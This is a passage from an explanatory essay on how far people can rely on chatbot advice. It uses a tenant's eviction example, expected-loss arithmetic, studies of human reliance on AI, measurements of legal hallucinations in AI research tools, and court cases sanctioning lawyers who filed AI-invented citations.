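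The comparison with other help also has to use the results people get with a chatbot, which may be worse than the chatbot's own test scores. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with frontier models of the time. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using whatever resources they normally would. So p should be the chance that the answer this user gets from her own description of the problem is right for her case.

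### Relying as far as the tests go

Another approach is to measure p and rely on the model accordingly. Samani and Atkeson propose this for robots and other autonomous systems, which engineers have long built from imperfect parts such as noisy sensors. They recommend testing a language model on inputs like those it will meet in use, and relying on it more or less as evidence accumulates. They would repeat the tests after each model update, which can make the earlier estimate out of date. They would also keep checking a sample of the model's contributions even after it had done well, because a system without these checks would not detect a decline.

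One of the systems Samani and Atkeson review, CALIPER, tests a language model's suggestions against measured results while it searches for good solutions to a problem. CALIPER did as well as a system that always used the suggestions in cases where they helped, and better in cases where they hurt, because it stopped using them. Samani and Atkeson acknowledge that studies of this kind are still few, and none of those they review involves a member of the public asking for advice.

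A housing charity could adopt the method by asking a chatbot about old eviction notices with known outcomes. To be reasonably sure that the chatbot clears the tenant's 97.1% threshold, the charity would want about 100 right answers in a row, because a model with exactly 97.1% accuracy would get that many about 5% of the time by luck. For a threshold of 77.7%, 12 right answers in a row would be about as convincing. The tenant has one notice and no answer key, so she depends on someone else to run the tests and publish the results. Even then, her notice may not resemble the ones the charity used.

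All these approaches imply that the tenant should not rely on the model's answer about the rent deduction alone. She cannot check the answer, the stakes are high, a wrong answer would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and 95% is below the threshold. If the £30 adviser is available, none of these approaches justifies deciding without consulting him.

They lead to different decisions about the eviction deadline if she can't reach an adviser. Under Bergstrom and West's rule, she would ignore the answer and lose £2,000, while under the argument from access to justice she would use it. An engineer would want to know whether anyone had tested the chatbot on similar notices, and would rely on it if the tests put p safely above 77.7%. On these figures, refusing to rely on the answer is a mistake. But the figures assume that she has no other help, and someone in a panic on a Thursday night may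 not think of the free advice line that opens at nine the next morning. It would be worth asking the chatbot who could check its answer before Friday, which is the kind of use that Bergstrom and West recommend.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's results are no more precise than the numbers put into it. In the rent example, acting is worth +£197 if p is 99% and −£730 if p is 90%, and the tenant has no way to tell which value is correct. With the eviction deadline, though, any value above 77.7% leads to the same decision, so a rough estimate of p, based on signs such as the kind of question and the sources cited, may be enough.

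She may not know L either, because the ignorance of housing law that stops her from judging the answer may also stop her from seeing what she could lose by acting on a wrong one. A tenant who has never heard that arrears can lead to eviction might think that withholding £300 of rent puts only £300 at risk, which would lower her threshold to 50%. Asking someone what happens if the advice is wrong is useful even when nobody can say whether it is wrong.

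The average loss of £215 combines a 95% chance of gaining £300 with a 5% chance of losing £10,000. A tenant with £800 in the bank may fear losing £10,000 far more than the average reflects, and she can allow for this by entering a larger L.

L is also an average over different mistakes. Samani and Atkeson warn that an estimate of a model's average error can hide rare, large ones. Suppose 4% of answers contain an error that costs £500 and 1% contain one that costs £48,000. The average loss per error is still £10,000. A check that caught every small error and missed every large one would catch 80% of errors, and the formula would value it at £400. But the check would actually save £20, less than its £30 cost. Checks should therefore be designed to catch the errors that would do the most damage.

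Sometimes the person who decides is not the one who bears most of the loss. If the council officer bases his drainage plan on a bad summary, residents are flooded, while he might only face an awkward meeting. Suppose relying on the summary saves him £300 worth of work if it is right, but leaves him £100 worse off and costs residents £10,000 if it is wrong. Counting only his own loss, he should rely on any summary with more than a 25% chance of being right. Including the residents' loss raises the threshold to about 97%. Courts have shifted some of the loss back to the people who could have checked. Blanchard and colleagues point out that judges in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations, treating these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors.

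The formula also treats each user separately, although millions of people may ask the same model similar questions. Suppose 10,000 tenants ask about the same new rule, each with a 5% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 500 tenants will get wrong answers, and charities and courts may be able to help many of them. If the errors all depend on whether the model has missed the change in the law, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 will get wrong answers. The expected loss per tenant is the same in both cases, but no advice service could cope with 10,000 misinformed tenants at once. However, once somebody notices a shared error, the developer can correct it for everyone.

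Shared errors also weaken checks. Samani and Atkeson note that models can make similar errors if they share training data or context, so a tenant may be reassured by a second chatbot that is repeating the first one's mistake. In a molecule-design study they describe, every model tested underestimated the same quantity, so no weighting of their predictions could remove the error. A second chatbot's d may therefore be much lower than its general accuracy suggests.

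### Measuring how well people rely on AI

Because researchers know the right answers, they can measure how well people rely on an AI, but the result depends on the measure they choose. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not separate the person's contribution from the AI's.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) developed the stricter approach, which considers only cases where the person and the AI disagree. It defines "relative AI reliance" as the rate at which people give up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and "relative self-reliance" as the rate at which they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong.

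The researchers tested the measures on about 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from a conventional text classifier, not a language model. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. In the group that saw only the classifier's advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier, and its figures were 39% and 69%. Only the increase in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and barely.

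The 72% seems more likely to reflect stubbornness than discernment, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People switched to correct advice only 30% of the time, so they kept their wrong answers 70% of the time, about as often as they kept their right ones. The group that saw the highlighted words did show some discernment, keeping 69% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones, but their final accuracy was only 56%, not significantly better than they had managed alone. This fits the pattern Fok and Weld describe, in which explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than the AI would alone.

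Discernment also requires that a person be able to recognise the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones. If all of an AI's errors were random, nobody could tell its good advice from its bad, and the best policy would be to rely on either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address a contradiction in earlier research about whether people follow AI too little or too much. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have followed it more. But most of the mistakes researchers count are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they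 follow it in the right cases, and by measuring both by the losses that mistakes cause.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Always following the AI scores 70. An ideal decision-maker who could tell from each case which of them to believe would score 100. The person follows the AI 80 times, 60 of them correctly, and keeps her own answer 20 times, 10 of them correctly, so she also scores 70. She has followed the AI ten times too often, but that explains only part of the shortfall. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly 80 times would have scored 90. So 10 of the 30 missing points come from following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 20 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They report each loss as a fraction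 of the 30 points that separate the ideal score from the better of the person and the AI alone.)

By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the same person has a relative AI reliance of 60 out of 70, or 86%, and a relative self-reliance of 10 out of 30, or 33%. These figures also suggest that she defers too much, but they don't show how many points she lost through each kind of mistake.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Another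 experiment, with hotel reviews, was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the participants.

The ideal score in these analyses is an upper estimate because it assumes the ideal decision-maker learned from the same cases she is scored on. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative version. But all three experiments tested older systems that gave short recommendations, and the results may not carry over to a chatbot's persuasive paragraphs.

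If they do, telling people to trust chatbots less would help only a little, because it changes how often they follow advice without helping them tell which advice is wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail. If a chatbot often got local licensing rules wrong, knowing that would help the tenant more than a general warning that it makes mistakes.

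## Legal citations and case research

Chatbots' errors in citing legal cases are well documented, so users can watch for them. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges' past decisions are part of the law, so lawyers cite cases to support their arguments. Chatbots imitate this practice, and a tenant who asks about her eviction notice may get an answer with two or three case names that look like proof.

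### Three questions about a cited case

When a language model cites a case, the reader needs to know whether the case exists, whether the answer describes it accurately, and whether it is still good law, meaning that no higher court or new statute has overturned it. Each question is harder to answer than the one before and requires a different tool.

Almost anyone can find out whether a case exists. An American citation such as 908 F.3d 49 refers to volume 908 of the Federal Reporter's third series, page 49. Google Scholar is free to search, and PACER, the federal courts' online records system, holds documents from individual cases. A search usually takes a minute or two. Decisions that never appeared in a printed series are harder to check, because they may have only a number in Westlaw or LexisNexis, the best-known subscription databases. Some law libraries have accounts that the public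 can use.

A citation's name and number must lead to the same case. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, in February 2026, New York federal judge Failla looked up a case that a lawyer had cited as *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, with two numbers. One led to a ruling on a criminal conviction and the other to a dispute about pet shops. The lawyer argued that his citation existed because a Google Scholar search, which he produced, had found a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.* But that case had a different number and concerned credit reporting, not the New York business law he was writing about.

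Asking a chatbot for the text of a case it cited does not verify that the case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court challenged them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The example comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

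A citation is misgrounded if the case is real but doesn't support the statement it is cited for. Someone has to read the case to find out. A reader can check a quotation by searching the decision for the exact words. Checking a paraphrase takes longer and needs some training, because the reader must distinguish what the court decided from its account of a losing argument or from a dissenting judge's opinion. The tenant could check a quotation but perhaps not a paraphrase.

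Lawyers dispute how much an inexact quotation matters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces an opinion in *Dixon v. Cartagena*. The lawyer, Blackburn, had used 17 quotations that did not match the cases he cited. He replied that every case was real, that each supported the point he had cited it for, and that the inexact quotations were paraphrases. The judge was still "deeply troubled." Even if Blackburn was right about the law, a reader would have to read the cases to confirm it, and accurate quotations would have made that much quicker.

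You can't tell from reading a case whether it is still good law, because that depends on what happened afterwards. Lawyers check with a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overturned it. The main citators belong to the subscription services, so the tenant would realistically need a law library or an adviser. The flags also need interpreting. Blackburn's opponent, Roc Nation, cited *Byrne v. Nezhat* and noted that the Supreme Court had displaced it "on other grounds". This meant that part of *Byrne* was no longer good law, but Roc Nation could still cite it for a different point.

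### What models knew about cases in 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic measurement of legal hallucinations, but its results are now dated. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on a random sample of decisions from three levels of the US federal courts. The simplest of its 14 tasks was to say whether a case existed, and harder ones asked for the case's central legal question or what happened to it later. An answer counted as a hallucination if it conflicted with the facts. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 58%, while Llama 2 hallucinated 88% of the time.

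All four models are long out of date. Even when they were current, the error rates would have been too high for ordinary legal questions, because a random federal case is more obscure than the ones lawyers cite most. The models did better on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent courts, which is broadly consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once. They often answered as if a false premise in the question were true, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Dahl and colleagues thought the risk was greatest for people without a lawyer, who also had the most to gain from using the models.

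### Research tools that search legal databases

By then legal publishers were selling tools that used retrieval to draw on their own collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, many of them meant to expose weaknesses, and registered them in advance so that they could not drop inconvenient ones. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it did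 not address the question or gave no proper citations for its factual claims.

Both publishers' tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time. GPT-4 did worse, so retrieval seemed to help. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), citing the version published in 2025, gives a range of 17% to 33% for legal tools with retrieval.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often. More than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. If no answer was counted as both incomplete and hallucinated, a lawyer who ignored the incomplete answers would have encountered hallucinations in more than two in five of the rest, well above the overall rate of 17%.

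The publishers' claims would be less false than they look if they meant something narrower by "hallucination", as they may have. Magesh and colleagues note that the Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, although a colleague of his had defined the word as plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis's promise was about linked citations, and a tool that links only to real cases can still get the law wrong.

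In a trial run before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI what standard courts apply to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is real and did set that test, so the mistake appears only when a reader asks the third question, whether the case is still good law. The researchers also asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool explained her supposed dissent with an argument about imported copyright works.

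Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is harder in law than in many other fields. Some legal questions have no settled answer to retrieve. A passage can closely match a question's wording but come from the wrong state or decade. A special rule may also conflict with a general one, and a model may apply the general rule even when the retrieved text includes the special rule, if the general rule appeared far more often in its training data.

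Courts still see errors from lawyers who use specialist tools. In 2023 Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel (*Farris*). The court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal providers, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to legal data.

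### Four AI products against lawyers in 2025

A later test shows how much better AI products had become at ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, used 200 questions about US law that law firms wrote to resemble their everyday work. It tested three products sold to lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT Team, a general product with web search. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Lawyers with research experience also answered the questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

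Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for citing valid and relevant sources, and 10% for being clear enough to pass to a client. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the three legal products. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, so their databases seem to have improved the citations more than the answers.

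Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment, answered from its training data anyway, and earned some of the points. Partial credit also affected the lawyers' scores. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, but Vals AI suspects that they lost points by writing shorter answers that left out some of what the law firms expected.

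Most participants, but not ChatGPT, did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, where scores were 14 points lower on average. When a question did not make the jurisdiction clear, Vals AI usually told the participants which law to search. Members of the public would have to know to specify the law themselves.

The published scores probably overstate how well legal products perform as a group, because vendors could withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing, so the test can't show whether the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools had improved since Magesh and colleagues tested them. Readers also can't directly compare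 the two studies' error rates, because Vals AI asked typical questions and graded the answers differently.

### Fourteen cases that did not exist

In the *Flycatcher* case, a toy company sued several online sellers over trademarks and stolen goods. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of faulty citations. At least 13 of the cases did not exist, and eight others were real but did not contain the words Feldman quoted.

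Feldman's excuse was that he could not verify some citations without a database subscription, which he had given up because of the cost. But he also told the court that he sometimes used Westlaw or LexisNexis at a bar association's library, and that this time he had been too busy to go. He said he found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, first with vLex, a research service with AI features, then with a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then with AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

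Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases the lawyer cited did not exist. She accepted that AI had invented them, but did not believe his theory that the automated checks had introduced the errors. She also found his description of his methods inconsistent, so the three rounds may not have happened quite as he described. The outcome was the same either way, because a lawyer must read the cases he cites, and by his own account he had not.

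He also kept making the same mistake. When the court ordered him to explain the brief, his reply included a quotation he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*. The court found with a Google search that the words came from an article about the case. He then proposed another brief containing the *Himmelstein* citation. On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, which lost because of its lawyer's conduct, without a decision on its defence. She wrote that she did not object to using AI for legal research, only to his repeated refusal to check the results.

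In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 for uncovering and reporting the errors. According to the National Law Review (2026), MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and Failla took 10% off the fees, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, adds that Feldman had given MacMull the "runaround" when he tried to collect directly. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the claim covers about 73 hours, including the time spent claiming the money.

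Looking up the cases would have cost far less. If each took three minutes, all 60 would have taken three hours, or $1,725 at the same rate. In the earlier formula, c was small and d was close to 1 for invented cases. But d applies only to checks that someone carries out, not to those merely planned.

### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Another AI program can check a brief against independent evidence by looking up each citation in a database of real decisions. Running the brief through a program that merely rereads the text also feels like checking, but it provides no such evidence. Feldman told MacMull that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations", so he knew of at least one gap.

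Even a program that looks things up can be wrong. Blackburn used one in *Dixon* and accused Roc Nation of 40 inaccurate citations. For one of these, the program had searched a Supreme Court decision for a quotation and found no match. Roc Nation replied that it had never attributed the words to that decision and had cited it only as the one that displaced *Byrne*. Blackburn would have seen this if he had read the sentence containing the citation. Such programs are useful for flagging suspect citations if someone then checks them.

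Mollick's point that people stop checking once a model is good enough applies here too. If a tool invents one case in 200 and the errors are independent, about a quarter of briefs with 60 citations will contain at least one fake. But a lawyer who checked several briefs in a row and found no fakes might reasonably feel that he was wasting his time.

A lawyer's statement that she checked her citations is not good evidence that she did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports a New York case in which a lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, told the court that she compared citations with legal databases by hand. The judge fined her $2,500. He called her statement obviously false for the briefs in question, because a manual search would have exposed the invented cases at once.

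Penalties don't always restore the habit of checking citations either. The National Law Review describes a New York case involving the company LiveVideo, in which invented citations kept appearing after a $10,000 penalty and a referral to a disciplinary committee. One filing contained a leftover line from an AI tool introducing a "revised and more coherent version" of the text. In June 2026 the court awarded the other side $85,056, partly because the company had filed motions that an earlier order prohibited. Other courts have been more lenient. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, in which a lawyer admitted citing an AI-invented case without checking it. The judge found that the lawyer had broken the rules but imposed no sanction.

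### When the other side misses it too

MacMull's list shows how an opponent can act as a second check, but an unreliable one. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that Brennan (2026) decided with two other judges in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. The government's lawyers did not notice. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the judges said this oversight also gave them pause, though less than the original failure did.

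The errors were in a section setting out the standard that an appeal court applies, which neither side disputed. Opponents have most reason to look up cases that hurt them, so an invented case that supports an agreed point can easily go unnoticed. The lawyer said she had copied the citations from another brief, but nobody could find that brief. She was a former chief immigration judge, so she had the skill to check the citations.

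AI may not have produced these citations. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the court considered such errors possible signs of AI but found the lawyer's denial that she had used it "plausible". If the other brief's author used AI, the invented cases had passed through at least one lawyer who did not use it. The court only admonished her, since she was contrite and the mistakes were unintentional.

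When the tenant reads an answer at home, no opponent checks it for mistakes until she acts on it. If she puts the citation in a letter to her landlord, his solicitor may be the first person to look it up.

### Why the number of known cases is not an error rate

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

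A rising count of court filings with invented cases doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. Calculating the error rate would also require the total number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 2% contain an invented case. The next year they file 100,000, and 0.5% do. The number of briefs with invented cases rises from 200 to 500, although the error rate falls by three quarters.

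The numerator is also incomplete, because a filing enters the database only if a court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and, with some exceptions, finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says he does not track every fake citation. The database omits invented cases that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge comments. If judges and opponents search harder, the count will rise even if what lawyers file does not change.

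Comparisons within the database have the same weakness. People without lawyers have more entries, but that doesn't show they make more mistakes per filing, because we don't know how many filings each group made with AI. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in the entries for American lawyers, but it is also very widely used, and 466 of those 587 entries don't identify a tool. An entry also doesn't necessarily mean that the lawyer was punished, since Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction.

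The database is still good evidence that newer models have not ended the problem. It also shows how courts respond, which helps a lawyer estimate L. Among entries for American lawyers that list a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000, so *Flycatcher* is far from typical.

### A real case can support a wrong answer

In *Dec*, the statement of the law was correct even though the cases cited for it were invented. The Lexis+ AI answer about abortion cited a real case but misstated the law. Finding a case on Google Scholar therefore rules out only an invented citation, and the tenant who finds hers there still needs to read it to see whether it supports the answer she was given.

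Courts and vendors give invented cases the most attention, partly because showing that a case doesn't exist is much quicker than arguing about what a real decision means. Lindsay also cited real cases on the right topic but completely mischaracterised their rulings. The judge in her case called such citations "grossly misleading", but left them out of his list of her fabricated citations.

For someone who cannot read case law, a better tool may help less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose an old tool gives 100 citations, of which ten are invented and five are misgrounded (real cases that do not support the claim). A new tool also gives 100, with none invented and five misgrounded, so the error rate falls from 15% to 5%. But a tenant who looked up every case to see whether it existed would already have discarded the ten invented ones. The new tool saves her some searching but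 leaves her with just as many errors she cannot detect.

A case may be real, accurately described and still good law, but concern a different kind of tenancy from hers. Deciding whether it governs her notice means applying the law to her facts.

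## Legal reasoning and advice for people without a lawyer

A tenant who pays for legal advice is mostly paying someone to apply the law to her situation. A chatbot will do this for free, but it usually combines several steps into one answer. Some of these steps have a right answer that she could look up, but good lawyers might disagree about others.

### The eviction question, step by step

Suppose the tenant receives a notice on 3 March telling her to leave by 30 April. Where she lives, a landlord must give two months' notice, or one month if he lives in the same building. A judge may also delay an eviction that would cause exceptional hardship. These rules are made up, but real housing law has similar rules. She asks a chatbot whether the notice is valid.

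To answer a tenant's question, a chatbot first has to work out which law applies. Housing law differs between Scotland and England, and between Texas and New York. The tenant's address determines which law applies, but she may not realise that she needs to mention it. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that when the consumer group Which? tested AI tools in September 2025, the tools commonly overlooked differences between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

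Next it has to find the rule. This step also has a right answer, which is whatever the law required on the day of the notice. The tenant could confirm it on an official website if she found the current version.

Then it needs the facts the rule depends on, such as where the landlord lives and when the notice arrived. These questions also have right answers, but the chatbot has only what she typed.

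Applying the rule may only require counting dates. If the landlord lives elsewhere, the required two months run from 3 March to 3 May, so the notice is too short, and hardly any lawyer would dispute that. But if he has a house in the country and sleeps in the basement flat three nights a week, lawyers could argue either way about whether he "lives" in the building.

A judge's discretionary decisions are harder to predict. If the tenant's son has exams in June, one judge might call an April eviction an exceptional hardship and another might not, and neither would have made a legal error.

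Finally, she has to choose what to do. If the notice is invalid, the landlord may simply send a correct one, so contesting it might gain her only a few weeks. She might do better to offer to leave in July in return for her deposit and a good reference. The better choice depends on what she wants and can afford, so even a correct answer that the notice is invalid may not be enough for her to decide.

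### Facts she doesn't know she should mention

A housing lawyer would know about the exception and ask where the landlord lives. The tenant has no reason to mention the basement flat, because she doesn't know the exception exists.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that studies how people use data, tested models on questions about government services and found that they don't always ask for the facts an answer depends on. Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. The person asking might not have noticed the omission, even after rereading the answer.

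A false assumption in the question can cause the same trouble. Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 Isa allowance (the amount a UK saver may put into tax-free accounts each year), when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without correcting the figure, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. A tenant who writes "I know he only has to give me a month" may likewise get advice based on her mistake.

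She can reduce the risk by asking the chatbot which facts would change its answer. She can't judge the legal question, but she is the best person to answer questions about the facts of her own case. The list of facts may still be incomplete, but it would be useful to bring to an adviser.

### The tasks that matter most are the hardest to test

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argued that the legal tasks AI could change most are also the hardest to evaluate. They considered whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the AI has access to all the relevant information, which they call observability. Sorting requests for help by area of law does well on both, because lawyers can label the same requests and compare the results. A court filing has no single correct version, since reasonable lawyers may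 choose different strategies. A prediction of a court's decision eventually proves right or wrong, but the documents may omit much of what decides the case.

On this account, researchers can readily test whether a chatbot finds the two-month rule, but not whether it advises the tenant well about fighting or leaving, so she will find the least evidence on that decision, where she needs it most.

Kapoor and colleagues were also sceptical of impressive test results. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. Kapoor and colleagues replied that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and that a model may have seen similar questions in training. They also cited a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did so, and many of the others gave the program text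 from the final judgment, which contains the verdict.

Models may do well at a task even if it is hard to test. A chatbot might give excellent advice about settling disputes without anyone being able to prove it. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, and their doubts about what models could do are now more out of date than their argument about evaluation. Later studies have tried to measure performance on several of the tasks they thought difficult.

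### Police stops and an answer key written by lawyers

In the United States, a police stop is legal only if the officer has reasonable suspicion of a crime, based on specific facts that the officer can state. For *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi obtained an unusually large set of attorneys' judgments about whether stops met this standard. After a lawsuit, attorneys for the plaintiffs had read officers' written accounts of 41,332 stops made in one large American city between 2012 and 2023, and coded each stop as legal or not. They rejected an account that contained little more than a claim that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, but accepted one in which a group of men had blocked a restaurant doorway for some time.

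Abrams and Choi fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on most of these codings, and then tested it on stops they had held back. The model matched the attorneys' codings 90.1% of the time. On the half of the stops where it was most confident, it matched them 98.7% of the time, which implies roughly 82% on the other half.

The attorneys coded 80.3% of all the stops as legal, so a program that called every stop legal would have matched them that often. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 made about half as many errors as such a program would. GPT-5.2, a newer and generally stronger model, received detailed instructions but no fine-tuning, and it matched the attorneys only 81.5% of the time. It was also overconfident in its most extreme scores. A tenant's chatbot is more like GPT-5.2 in this test, because nobody is likely to have trained it on thousands of lawyers' decisions about notices like hers.

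The 90.1% figure is the model's accuracy only if the plaintiffs' attorneys coded the stops correctly. They worked for one side of a lawsuit about illegal stops, and only one of them coded each stop. On 1,311 stops that the city's attorney also reviewed, the two sides agreed 87.0% of the time. Abrams and Choi suggest that the model may therefore be near the limit of what is possible on a question where experts disagree, although they acknowledge that the two sides' opposing interests may have lowered their agreement. But the model was trained on the plaintiffs' attorneys' codings, so it may have matched them more often than the city's attorney did only because it had learned their habits. The codings also depend on officers' written accounts, and officers may leave out or exaggerate what happened.

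The model tended to be less confident about the stops on which lawyers disagreed. The two sides agreed on 95.6% of the stops in the eighth where the model was most confident, but on only 65.4% where it was least confident. A chatbot that could tell the tenant with similar reliability when lawyers might well disagree would be very useful to her.

This study weakens Kapoor and colleagues' argument a little. Researchers can test a model on legal judgments if lawyers have already made tens of thousands of them from the same written record. Even then, they are measuring agreement with those lawyers, and few legal questions have a comparable set of judgments.

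### Law students with AI tools

Researchers can also have lawyers grade finished work, which doesn't require a single correct answer. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students with GPT-4 worked much faster than those without it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

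In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal product Vincent AI, which uses retrieval. Each of the 127 students completed six assignments, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. The assignments included an email to a client, a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), and the grading was blind. Both tools significantly raised productivity on five of the six assignments, by 50% to 130%. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covered an earlier draft, reports quality gains on four assignments of about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI.

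Those gains came mainly from clearer, better-organised and more professional writing. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task where students analysed a single document in front of them. That is a modest reason for the tenant to give a chatbot the notice itself instead of describing it. The students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI, across roughly 250 assignments per tool.

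Both tools are now old, and results have kept improving. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a later trial with about 100 students, in which AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% without reducing their understanding of the law.

These trials show that researchers can evaluate open-ended legal work, at least when they can pay lawyers to read it. But the participants had all studied law and could reject bad suggestions, which a tenant without a lawyer usually can't do. If a tool improves the writing more reliably than the legal reasoning, the tenant gets a more convincing letter without knowing whether her argument is any better.

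### Models compared with judges

To advise the tenant about exceptional hardship, a chatbot has to predict how a judge would rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not.

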